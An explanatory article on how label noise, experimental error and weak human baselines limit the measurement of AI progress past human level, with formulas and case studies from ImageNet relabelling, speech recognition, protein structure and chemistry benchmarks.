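# Label noise and experimental error as limits on measuring AI progress past human level

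## What do "human level" and "ground truth" mean in a benchmark?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI systems. Its test set contains photographs, recordings, questions or other items, each paired with a reference answer. Depending on the field, the reference may be a label, transcript, translation, diagnosis or measured structure. A system's score measures how often, or how closely, its output matches the references. Many benchmarks also include a human baseline, which is the score people get against the same references. When a system's score passes this baseline, its makers usually announce that it has reached or exceeded "human level".

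Researchers often call the references "ground truth", but references come from people or instruments, and both introduce errors. For a long time these errors hardly mattered, because systems made many more. If a system misreads 40% of photographs, labels that are wrong on 3% of them have little effect on its score. Once the system's own error rate falls to a few per cent, errors in the references account for a large part of its measured error.

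### A photograph and a sentence

In ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition, a system sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and each photograph has one accepted label. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) re-examined the benchmark's validation images and found that one labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images on which the system's first guess matches the label, so "suspension bridge" is marked wrong for this image and "pier" is marked correct.

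Speech benchmarks work in much the same way. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the speech company Hume AI, gives an example from a European Parliament recording. The speaker says "we should return to Geneva format", but the reference transcript reads "we should return to the Geneva format". The standard measure, word error rate, is the number of words a system inserts, deletes or substitutes, divided by the number of words in the reference. A system that writes down exactly what the speaker said is counted as deleting one of the seven reference words, which gives it an error rate of 14%.

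### Label noise and disagreement

Errors in the references are called label noise. Some are random, such as a worker's slip of the mouse, and no system can predict them. Others are systematic. The parliamentary transcripts, for instance, tend to omit courtesies, so "Thank you Mr. President" becomes "Mr. President", and a system can learn to omit them too.

Typical error rates are a few per cent. *RankJudge* (2026) cites audits that found an average error rate near 3% across the ten most-cited vision benchmarks, and roughly 6% in heavily used parts of MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam for language models. In the parliamentary speech data, Lebryk and colleagues flagged about 3% of the reference words, but 40% of the clips contained at least one flagged word.

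Estimates of label error depend on how carefully the labels are checked. The organisers of ImageNet used search engines to find candidate pictures for each category, then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, whether each picture contained an object of that category. They included a picture if a convincing majority voted yes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the organisers later checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 wrong labels, or 0.3%. Volkov and colleagues put the share of wrong labels at about 12%. They examined the validation images instead of the test images, which may explain a little of the difference. Their procedure probably explains more, because they revised the category definitions and trained their annotators on groups of related categories, whereas the earlier workers had judged one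 category at a time. A reverse image search traced one picture labelled "Saharan horned viper" to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake turned out to be a sidewinder. The two species look almost identical to a non-expert, so more votes from the same crowd would probably not have caught the error.

Annotator disagreement is a separate quantity that measures how often two qualified people give different answers to the same item. Careful annotators can disagree, and they can also agree on a wrong answer. Disagreement is high in some fields where the reference is an expert's opinion. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma*, eight expert pathologists reviewed 792 suspicious skin lesions and agreed unanimously on 53.5% of them. At least five of the eight agreed on 90.9%, so a majority vote would supply a label for most of the lesions, including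 many on which at least one expert dissented. The panel also disagreed with the local pathologists' original diagnoses in 14.9% of cases, so scoring an AI system against the local diagnoses would have been a noticeably different test from scoring it against the panel's.

### Four things that get called a ceiling

People say a benchmark has hit a ceiling when its scores bunch together near the top. "Ceiling" can refer to at least four situations that call for different remedies.

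Wrong references produce a measurement ceiling in the strict sense, which is the score that a system that is always right would get against them. Better references would raise this kind of ceiling. *TamilEOT* (2026) tests whether software can tell when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, using labels based on two sources. The sources agree on 62.3% of the test clips, where the label is right 99.3% of the time. Where they conflict, it is right 93.5% of the time. The weighted average is 97.1%, and a score much above that would mean that a system was matching the labellers' errors. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on one listener's judgement of 197 clips, and three of those judgements turned out to be wrong. The ceiling makes little practical difference for now, because the best model scored 86.13%.

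A different problem arises when an item has several valid answers and the benchmark accepts only one. An ImageNet picture labeled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile telephone and a T-shirt, all of them ImageNet categories. The label typically comes from the search query that retrieved the image, and nothing in the picture makes the mouse the right answer. Volkov and colleagues found more than one valid label on 33.3% of the images. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) pointed out that top-1 accuracy therefore understates how good a model is, because the model loses points for naming another object in the picture. Speech benchmarks have the same problem with spelling, because "Mr" and "Mister" sound alike and the transcript contains only one of them. The reference answers in these cases may be correct, but the scoring rule needs repair and could accept any valid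 answer.

Sometimes the input does not contain enough information to determine the answer. Lebryk and colleagues created such cases deliberately by silencing a number in a recording. The transcript accurately recorded the speaker's words, "50 international US experts", but nobody who listened to the altered clip could hear the 50. Other tasks have this problem without any tampering. On GoEmotions, a test in which systems name the emotion in a piece of text, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least about 33% of the remaining error is irreducible, meaning that no system could remove it given the same text. The estimate varies considerably with the statistical method. More careful labelling does not help in such cases, but a richer input, such as the rest of the conversation, might.

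Finally, a test may have too few items. A system whose true accuracy is 90% will usually score between 84% and 96% on 100 questions, just by chance. On 10,000 questions the range shrinks to less than a point either way, but adding questions doesn't fix the other three problems. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores can no longer reliably separate the best models and those models perform close to the highest level observed. By their index, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, and benchmarks with larger test sets showed less of it. They distinguish saturation from human level, since two systems can both beat the human baseline and still differ measurably from each other.

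A single benchmark can have all of these problems at once. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged items in tests for language models and found among them errors copied unchanged from older datasets, as well as questions with duplicate options or no stable best answer. The score alone does not show which of these problems is holding a system back.

### Whose level is "human level"?

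The human baseline needs the same scrutiny as the references. On ImageNet, "human level" has generally meant one person's top-5 error rate of 5.1%. Top-5 error counts an answer as wrong only if none of five guesses matches the label. This person practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at roughly one a minute. A second labeller, who had practised on 100, got 12.0% wrong. Both were wrong on 2.4% of the 204 images they both labelled, so that would be the pair's error rate if someone always picked the better answer. Human error on this test therefore depends on how well prepared the labellers are and whether one person's answers are used or the better of two. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first published result to beat the 5.1% figure, but added that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

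Other fields fill the two roles differently.

| Field | Who or what supplies the reference | Who or what "human level" refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Images (ImageNet) | Crowd workers, by majority vote | One trained labeller |
| Speech (telephone conversations) | Transcripts that come with the test set | Professional transcribers at a commercial firm |
| Protein structure | Laboratory experiments | No person; the comparison is with the accuracy of the experiment |
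| Translation | Professional translators | A professional's translation, as other people rate it |
| Radiology | One or more radiologists | Individual radiologists, sometimes the same ones |

For years researchers cited a human error rate of 4% on telephone conversations. When Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, looked for the source, they found only a "personal communication". They slipped the test recordings into the weekly workload of a transcription firm, where one person transcribes and a second corrects, and measured human error rates of 5.9% on conversations between strangers and 11.3% on calls between friends and relatives. Their own system's error rates were 5.8% and 11.0%, slightly below the measured human rates but above the old 4% figure.

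Predicted protein structures are compared with structures measured by instruments. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that the predictions of DeepMind's AlphaFold2 differed from the experimental structures by about 1.5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) at CASP14, a blind test of structure prediction held in 2020. Part of such a gap can be experimental error, the difference between a measured value and the true one. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes three targets for which laboratories had nuclear magnetic resonance data. The prediction fitted the data at least as well as the laboratory's own structure for two of them, and worse for the third. Researchers can check a reference structure against the measurements that produced it in this way, but they can't do the same for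 a photograph labelled by majority vote.

In radiology benchmarks, the same people can supply both the ground truth and the human baseline. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) had four radiologists label 420 chest X-rays for pneumonia, then scored every reader, including the model, against the labels of the others. The model's F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.435, above the radiologists' average of 0.387 but below the best radiologist's 0.442. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* used different radiologists for each role. Two senior radiologists agreed on a reference for each CT scan, with a third adjudicating if they could not, and four other radiologists served as the human baseline.

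The best-known critique of human baselines, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023), examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten English language-understanding tasks. The leading systems of the time beat the human baseline on six of them. The systems answered the full test sets, but for six tasks people answered only 100 random questions per task, which in one case was 3% of the test. Where pay was recorded, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. On most tasks the human score came from a majority vote among several workers, but on one it was the average of individuals working alone. SuperGLUE also has label noise. One reading-comprehension question asks what affects a moving object's change of motion, and its reference labels mark "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. People got 18.2% of the answers wrong on that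 task, and it is hard to see how they could have foreseen labels like these.

The paper concluded that nobody had real evidence either that the systems were superhuman or that people were still better. Its conclusion applies to the models of early 2023, and today's are far stronger, but its objections to the baselines still hold because a better model doesn't improve a human score based on 100 questions. The objections also apply beyond SuperGLUE. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed human baselines across AI evaluations, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises the faults that such work has documented: small or convenience samples of people, different test items for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

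Newer proposals define the human more explicitly, but in different ways. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting the percentage that a system outperforms. Romero and colleagues would compare systems with the whole world's population, whose performance they estimate by extrapolating from existing test data. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience in the relevant areas, had at least two attempt each task, and used the best attempt as its baseline. A system could score far above the median adult and well below the *TasteVal* baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, leaves the choice of people to developers but asks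 them to disclose how many took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, and how their test differed from the machine's.

Even a well-chosen human baseline does not correct errors in the reference transcripts, and past human level those errors can hide real gains or reward false ones. A speech system that stops inserting the unspoken "the" before "Geneva format" gets a worse score even though it has improved. This is a hidden gain, a real improvement that the benchmark cannot show. A spurious gain occurs when a system learns to insert the "the", which improves its score but not its transcription. Lebryk and colleagues found this second pattern in practice: the highest-scoring open-source speech models often reproduced the reference wording even where the recording contradicted it. For any system that has passed the human baseline, we therefore need to determine when real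 improvements stop being observable and when score gains stop reflecting real improvement.

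## How do wrong answers in the key change a measured score?

Suppose each item in a benchmark has one right answer, which the input determines. A system's true accuracy, a, is the share of items it gets right, and e is the share of reference labels that are wrong. The system's measured accuracy is the share of items on which its answer matches the label.

A match can happen in two ways. The system and the label may both be right. If the label errors are random, and so fall equally often on items the system gets right and items it gets wrong, this happens on a(1 − e) of the items. Or both may be wrong in the same way. They are both wrong on (1 − a)e of the items, and if q is the chance that a wrong answer then matches the wrong label, they match on (1 − a)eq. Adding the two gives:

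measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)eq

On a yes-or-no test there is only one way to be wrong, so q = 1 and the formula simplifies to e + a(1 − 2e). Each extra point of true accuracy adds 1 − 2e points to the score. Angluin and Laird derived the same relation in *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988) while working out how many examples a program needs to learn a rule when some are mislabeled. They required fewer than half of the examples to be mislabeled, because at half the slope, 1 − 2e, is zero and the labels contain no information.

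Real labels can be worse than that. *TamilEOT*, the test of whether a Tamil speaker has finished a turn, first used a simple rule that took a pause inside a single segment of the transcript to mean the speaker had not finished. A listener who judged such clips without seeing the labels agreed with the rule on only 44.4%. With e at 55.6%, the slope is about −0.11, so a model that became better at judging these clips would on average have lost points. *TamilEOT* then replaced the rule with an audio language model, which agreed with the listener on 97.5% of all the clips checked.

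When there are many possible answers, as with ImageNet's 1,000 categories, two random mistakes rarely match, so q is near 0 and measured accuracy is about a(1 − e). With 10% of the labels wrong, the two cases give the following scores.

| True accuracy | Measured, many answers (q near 0) | Measured, two answers (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| 90% | 81.0% | 82.0% |
| 98% | 88.2% | 88.4% |
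| 99% | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

A perfect system scores 1 − e, the measurement ceiling, which is 90% in both columns. Below the ceiling, the measured gap between two systems is the true gap multiplied by 1 − e − eq, so a one-point lead appears as 0.9 or 0.8 of a point. If that multiplier is positive and the same for both systems, the better system scores higher on average, though it can still score lower by chance on a particular test.

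In practice too, fairly bad labels can leave rankings almost unchanged. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, ranked 17 email filters by comparing them in pairs. When they replaced careful labels with labels from web volunteers, about 7% of which were wrong, two pairs of adjacent filters swapped ranks and the other 13 filters kept theirs. With a second set of volunteer labels, no filter moved by more than two places.

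A system can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* with a toy problem that has eight possible inputs, two classes and a one-in-four chance that any label is wrong. A classifier that exactly fits eight training examples copies their errors and is right on 75% of inputs. With 32 examples, correct labels outnumber wrong ones for each input, and the best-fitting classifier is right every time. It still agrees with only 75% of its training labels, and it would score about 75% on a new test set labelled in the same way.

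### How a machine's lead shrinks

Error rates are easier to work with near the ceiling. If a system's true error is r, its measured error is e + r(1 − e − eq), which is close to e + r when both are small. Suppose that 3% of the labels are wrong, close to the average in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, and that the true error is 2% for a person and 1% for a machine. With many possible answers, their measured errors are 4.94% and 3.97%. The machine makes half as many mistakes as the person, but its measured error is only about a fifth lower.

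The same reasoning explains why the disagreement rate between two annotators overstates how often each one is wrong. If each errs independently on a share e of items, only the first is wrong on e(1 − e) of them and only the second is wrong on another e(1 − e). When e is small, they therefore disagree on about 2e of the items. Two annotators who each have a 5% error rate will disagree on nearly 10% of items.

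Errors in the reference answers limit how good a machine can look. If one annotator with error rate e writes the references and another of equal skill provides the human baseline, the measured human error is about 2e. A machine that is always right has a measured error of e. So a machine can appear to make about half as many errors as a person, but no fewer unless it reproduces errors in the references.

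The 2e rule assumes that the two people make unrelated mistakes. Cormack and Kołcz's data can test this assumption, because 80,476 emails had one careful label and two volunteer labels. Each set of volunteer labels differed from the careful labels on 6.9% of messages. If the mistakes were unrelated, the two volunteer sets would have differed from each other on about 12.8% of messages, but they differed on 10.1%. Both volunteer labels differed from the careful label on 1,467 messages, roughly four times as many as expected by chance, though a few of these may be mistakes in the careful labels. Halving the disagreement rate gives an estimated error rate of 5.0%, which understates the volunteers' error. Disagreement alone therefore gives only a rough estimate of label error, and better estimates need either a trusted reference or further assumptions.

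### The cost in test items

Random label errors don't change which of two systems scores higher on average, but they increase the number of items needed to detect the difference. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many noisily labelled items it takes to match one perfectly labelled item when estimating a classifier's error. They assumed that the labeller's error rate is known and that the labeller's mistakes are independent of the classifier's. They found that the number can be surprisingly low for realistic error rates.

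Wrong labels increase the number of items needed to measure a classifier's error rate precisely, and the increase is larger for better classifiers. If 3% of the labels on a yes-or-no test are wrong, a classifier that errs on 10% of items needs about 1.4 times as many items as it would with clean labels to get the same precision. A classifier that errs on 1% needs about 4.3 times as many, because most of the mismatches between its answers and the key are the labeller's mistakes.

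Comparing two good systems is harder still. Suppose that one is truly 98% accurate and the other 99%, and that a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a 5% risk of reporting a difference where none exists (5% significance). If each system answers its own random sample, the standard approximation for the number of items per system is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

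where p₁ and p₂ are the expected scores and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance and power. With clean labels the bracket is 0.0295 and the squared gap is 0.0001, so each system needs about 2,300 items. With 10% random label error and many possible answers, the expected scores fall to 88.2% and 89.1%. The bracket grows to 0.201, the squared gap shrinks to 0.000081, and each system needs about 19,500 items.

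Most of that eightfold increase comes from the bracketed term, which represents chance variation in the scores. A score near 88% varies far more from sample to sample than a score near 98%. On its own, the narrower gap would cause an increase of only about 25%.

Testing both systems on the same items removes nearly all of this penalty. When many answers are possible, a wrong label makes both systems lose the same point, so the difference between their scores depends only on items where exactly one system gets the point. If the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, about 2,300 shared items are enough with clean labels and about 2,600 with 10% label error. If the weaker system also makes every mistake the better one makes, the figures fall to roughly 780 and 860. Yes-or-no tests benefit somewhat less, because whenever the systems disagree, a wrong label gives the point to the one that was wrong.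 With unrelated mistakes and 10% label error, such a test needs about 3,600 shared items.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the reduction in variance from comparing models on the same questions "free", and recommends that technical reports include the differences in their scores, with standard errors. The reduction is largest when the models tend to do badly on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that the variance of the difference can fall to zero when two models' scores are perfectly correlated.

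A leaderboard compares many pairs of models at once, which increases the chance of finding a false difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) analysed six language models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking are justified only after accounting for both the shared questions and the number of comparisons. Six models make 15 pairs, so if all six were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce 0.75 false differences on average.

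### Label errors with a pattern

More items do not help when the label errors are systematic. They give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

Suppose that 3% of the labels on a test are wrong in a way that a system could learn. System A answers all of those items correctly and makes mistakes on another 1%, so its true accuracy is 99%, but it is marked wrong on both groups and scores 96%. System B has learned to reproduce the wrong label on 2.5% of items and makes its own mistakes on another 1.5%, so its true accuracy is 96%, but it gets credit for the labels it reproduced and scores 98%. The less accurate system ranks higher, and its score is above the 97% that a perfectly accurate system would get. In general, a system scores above 1 − e, where e is the share of wrong labels, when the label errors it reproduces outnumber its mistakes on correctly labelled items.

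Cormack and Kołcz describe the same problem for spam filters. If 6% of the labels are wrong, a filter with a true error of 0.5% can have a measured error from 5.5%, when all its mistakes coincide with label errors, to 6.5%, when none do. For a filter with a true error of 1%, the range is 5% to 7%, so the worse filter can have the lower measured error.

Estimating the true error from the measured score is just as uncertain. On a yes-or-no test with 6% label error, a measured error of 6.5% could mean a true error anywhere from 0.5% to 12.5%. Lam and Stork derived bounds for cases where the labeller's and the classifier's mistakes are related, and Cormack and Kołcz describe those bounds as wide.

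Label errors can change a ranking if labellers confuse one class more often than another, even when the errors can't be learned from individual items. In a test where half the pictures show horned vipers and half show sidewinders, labellers might call 40% of the sidewinders horned vipers but never make the opposite mistake. A system that misidentifies 10% of the sidewinders would then score 79%, although its true accuracy is 95%. A system that misidentifies 5% of the horned vipers would score 77.5%, with a true accuracy of 97.5%. The first system scores higher despite making more mistakes because its mistakes often match the labels.

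Even so, a perfect system would get the highest score on this test, 80%. Chen and colleagues proved that a perfect system always scores highest if the chance of each wrong label depends only on the item's true class and the correct label remains the most common one for every class. Their theorem does not guarantee that imperfect systems will be ranked in the right order.

Label errors can also cluster on items that systems find hard. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) relates true and measured error through the covariance between a model's accuracy and the label error rate, which describes how the two vary together across items. As an extreme case, suppose that 3% of labels are wrong, and a system with 98% true accuracy makes all its mistakes on those items, with answers that differ from the wrong labels. It scores 97%, the same as a perfect system, so correcting its mistakes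 would improve the system without changing its score.

### When the reference is a measurement

Some references are quantities, such as the position of an atom or how strongly a drug binds to a protein. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) sets out the usual model, in which an observed value is the true value plus an error. A prediction therefore differs from a measurement by the model's error minus the measurement's error. If the two errors are independent and centred on zero, the cross term averages to zero, so the mean squared difference over many items is the sum of the two error variances.

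If a model has a typical error of 1.0 ångström and the experimental structure it is compared with has a typical error of 0.5 ångströms, the measured discrepancy is √(1.0² + 0.5²), or about 1.12 ångströms. The experimental error adds only 0.12 here, but its influence grows as the model improves. Halving the model's error to 0.5 lowers the discrepancy to 0.71, halving it again lowers it only to 0.56, and a perfect model would still show a discrepancy of 0.5.

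Kolmar and Grulke (2021), in *The effect of noise on the predictive limit of QSAR models*, applied this reasoning to software that predicts the properties of chemicals from their structure. They hypothesized that such a model can be more accurate than the data it learned from, contrary to what chemists often say, but that nobody can confirm this with test values that contain the same kind of error. They also cite an analysis of 358,523 drug-metabolism measurements in which 87% had no repeat, which makes the experimental error hard to estimate.

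If the error in a dataset's answers has been estimated, the estimate can be used to calculate a ceiling on a model's measured score. Crusius, Cipcigan and Biggin (2024), in *Are we fitting data or noise?*, calculated such limits for nine datasets from chemistry and materials science. One contains 1,513 compounds that bind to a particular enzyme, with an estimated experimental error of 0.69 on a logarithmic scale. A perfect model would have a measured error of 0.69, and a model exactly as noisy as the experiment would have 0.98. The best published model they found had 1.32, so there was still room to improve.

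For four of the nine datasets, however, the best models had reached or passed one of these limits. On a test of how easily compounds pass through a layer of cells, even a perfect model should have had an average error of at least 0.34, but the best reported error was 0.27. Crusius and colleagues suggest that such models may be fitting noise, but no model can predict purely random errors in test values it has never seen, except by luck. It seems more likely that the estimate of experimental error was too high, or that the errors follow a pattern shared by the training and test data.

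Errors in the reference values also shrink correlations, an effect called attenuation that Charles Spearman described in 1904. The observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability, which is the share of the variation in the reference values that reflects real differences. If the reliability is 0.81, predictions that correlate perfectly with the truth show a correlation of 0.90, and a true correlation of 0.80 appears as 0.72. *Performance of regression models as a function of experiment noise* (2019) derives similar limits for mean squared error and R², the share of variation that a model explains, from the experimental noise alone.

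*Bombadil* (2026), which describes a model that interprets electrical signals from plants, shows that the ceiling on a score depends on what counts as noise. It estimates ceilings from repeated instrument readings on up to 177 plants, and gets 0.91 to 0.97 for measures based on fluorescence and 0.75 for another quantity. The repeat readings came from different leaves, while the model's labels always came from one tagged leaf per plant. *Bombadil* therefore excludes differences between leaves from the noise, because counting them would have lowered the ceilings and made the model look closer to perfect. The ceilings apply only to how well predictions follow changes over time. They don't account for constant errors, such as an instrument that always reads two units too high, because these don't affect a correlation.

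### A ceiling stated in advance

*TamilEOT* is one of the few benchmarks that come with an estimate of their own ceiling, in this case 97.1%. The estimate is useful even though the best model scored only 86.13%. If the errors in the other 2.9% of labels are independent of the model's errors, the two-answer formula puts the model's true accuracy at about 88.4%. Independence is doubtful, because the same audio language model labelled both the training and the test clips, and a system trained on those labels may have learned the labelling model's mistakes. Without that assumption, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 83.2% to 89.0%. A future model that scored 97.1% might be right on every clip, or wrong on as many as 5.8% of them.

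## Has image recognition kept improving since it passed the human score on ImageNet?

Several teams have relabelled some or all of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so researchers can score the same models against better labels. These new scores confirm that models kept improving after they passed the human score in 2015. They also indicate that the standard score overstates the improvement, because the best models have partly learned to predict which label ImageNet's own procedure would produce.

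### The score that models passed in 2015

The 5.1% human error rate comes from one labeller, who picked five categories for each image from the full list, with 13 example pictures beside each name. GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet competition, got 6.8% of the same images wrong.

Many of the human mistakes came from unfamiliarity with the categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* attributes 37% of the first labeller's errors to confusing similar breeds, species or other fine-grained classes, and another 24% to overlooking the right category. The second labeller, who had practised less, overlooked the right category in nearly half of their errors.

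The first system to pass the human score, in February 2015, had a top-5 error of 4.94%. Its lead of 0.16 points means little, because the human score was measured on only 1,500 images and is uncertain by about 1.1 points either way. The system and the person also had different weaknesses. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, the system recognised a komondor (a Hungarian sheepdog) and a coucal (a relative of the cuckoo), which most people could not name, but it got 49% of the letter openers wrong.

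### Three faults in the labels

ImageNet's crowd workers judged one category at a time, so a wrong label could look plausible to them. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car".

The second fault is that pictures with several objects have only one label, which may not name the main object. In one picture labelled "picket fence", the fence is in the background, behind a groom, a suit and a gown. The third fault is that some categories are duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or overlap, as when an African elephant with tusks also counts as a "tusker".

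An ImageNet label can be an arbitrary choice among several valid ones. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found exact copies of 797 validation images in the training set, each with a different label from the validation image. Of the 331 copies they could check against lists of valid labels, 219 had a label that was also valid for the validation image. A system that had memorised the training labels for those 219 pictures would be marked wrong for giving a correct answer.

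### How Beyer and colleagues relabelled the images

Beyer and colleagues wanted people to compare possible labels side by side, but nobody can keep 1,000 categories in mind. They therefore used image models to propose candidates. To find the best combination of the 19 models available, they had five computer vision experts label 256 images. The six models they chose proposed 97.1% of the labels that the experts considered valid, with an average of 7.4 candidates per image.

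The team kept the original label without further checks for the roughly half of images where all the models agreed with it. For each of the other 24,889 images, five raters judged whether each candidate label was present, answering yes, no or maybe. A statistical model estimated each rater's reliability and combined the answers. For animals, the original label counted as a sixth vote because it often drew on expert websites. The process produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team discarded the remaining 3,163 images, for which no candidate label was accepted.

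The new score, ReaL accuracy (from "reassessed labels"), counts an answer as correct if it matches any accepted label. Beyer and colleagues split their models into a weaker and a stronger half by the old score and fitted a line to each. Each extra point on the old score came with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy in the weaker half, but only 0.51 in the stronger half. Two of the stronger models, BiT-M and Noisy Student, differ by 2.98 points on the old score but by 1.53 on ReaL.

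Random labeling errors cannot explain the drop. Errors in the old labels would make each point on the old score correspond to slightly more than a point of true accuracy, and errors in the ReaL labels would lower both slopes by the same proportion. The more likely explanation is that the stronger models gained points on the old labels by matching ImageNet's choice of label on pictures where earlier models' answers had been just as good.

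The original labels have a ReaL accuracy of 90.02% when scored as if they were a model's answers. Noisy Student reached 90.55%, BiT-L 90.54%, and a combination of three models 91.20%. These models had learned from labels with the same faults, yet raters accepted their answers slightly more often than the original labels. BiT-L had helped propose the candidate labels, which may have favoured it. Noisy Student had not, so any correct answer that only it gave would have counted as wrong.

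To test whether models exploit the labelling procedure, Beyer and colleagues imagined an "unbiased oracle", which knows all the accepted labels for a picture and picks one at random. On pictures labelled "desktop computer", which usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, the oracle would match the original label 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time, and even the much older VGG-16 matched it 60.0% of the time. The best models also beat the oracle across the 253 categories with the most ambiguous labels. The team concluded that a significant fraction of progress on ImageNet came from exploiting biases in the labels.

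A follow-up study also found real progress. Raters looked at model answers that had been counted as mistakes, next to the supposedly correct labels and example pictures of both categories. The number of clear mistakes fell steadily from the weakest model to the strongest, on both the old labels and ReaL. Some of the supposed mistakes were correct, much more often with the old labels. Raters could not decide about others, particularly where two animals looked alike.

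### A stronger human baseline

The 2015 comparison tested a machine against a person with limited practice. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues gave people more preparation. Three members of the team first judged whether each of 182,597 predictions, made by 72 models on about 40,000 images, was valid. Five members then trained on 3,000 other images. They wrote a labelling guide with entries for 431 categories, and a dog-show judge helped with the hardest breeds.

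The five people labelled 2,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a later copy of the test. Every model scored lower on ImageNetV2, but the people did about as well on both. The median labeller spent 36 hours. On the ImageNet half, where any valid label counted as correct, the people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best model scored 95.5%. By this measure, the models of early 2015 were 3 to 9 points worse than the five people, so the announcement that machines had passed human level was about five years early.

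The people did best on the 590 categories of manufactured objects, where they scored 97.0% to 99.1%, against 95.0% for the best model. All five misidentified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. The same people took the test and helped decide which answers were valid, so their shared misconceptions could have raised the human scores. The team reduced this risk by hiding each person's answers during the final review and mixing in predictions from models. The best score also came from someone who had not seen the test images before.

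Two years later, Vasudevan and colleagues tested ViT-3B, a large Google model, on the 20,000 ImageNet images that Shankar's team had relabelled. It scored 96.3%. A panel of five then examined all 676 apparent mistakes. In one case they identified the city from a bridge in the background and looked up its taxis to confirm that a yellow car was a taxi. They decided that 298 of the mistakes, or 44%, were correct answers, unclear cases or faults in the reference labels, which raised the model's accuracy to 97.9%.

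About 40% of the remaining 378 mistakes were "major", meaning that a person who knew the categories would find them obviously wrong. In one, the model called a picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle. A second model, Greedy Soups, made 249 mistakes after the same kind of review, and 35.7% of those were major. The number of major mistakes fell from 155 to about 89, a real improvement, even though the old top-1 score rose by only 1.4 points.

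On the 1,000 images that people had also labelled, Greedy Soups scored 98.6% and the best human scored 97.4%. On objects, the same person scored 99.0% and Greedy Soups scored 98.8%, a difference of about one image.

Because the panel examined only apparent mistakes, its review could raise a model's score but rarely lower it. When a model's answer matched a wrong reference label, it counted as correct and the panel didn't review it. Finding such errors requires relabelling images regardless of whether a model appeared to get them wrong.

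### What the 2026 labels changed

Volkov and colleagues published their new labels, called ReImageNet, in August 2026. Their figure of about 12% wrong labels combines 4,150 images that show a different ImageNet category from the one on the old label and 1,886 images (3.8% of the total) that show none of the 1,000 categories. Removing the second group leaves 48,114 usable images.

The table shows how five models score on them. Under the new labels, any valid answer counts as correct. The last two columns cover only pictures with one valid label and split them by whether the old label was right.

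| Model | Old labels | New labels | New labels, where old was right | New labels, where old was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | 78.9% | 45.7% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% | 42.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 36.3% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 35.6% |

GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, general-purpose models that handle both text and images, gained 5 to 6 points from the new labels. SigLIP2-g, which learned by matching pictures to text, gained about 2 points. EfficientNet-L2 and EVA-02, which learned directly from ImageNet's training labels, gained less than a point.

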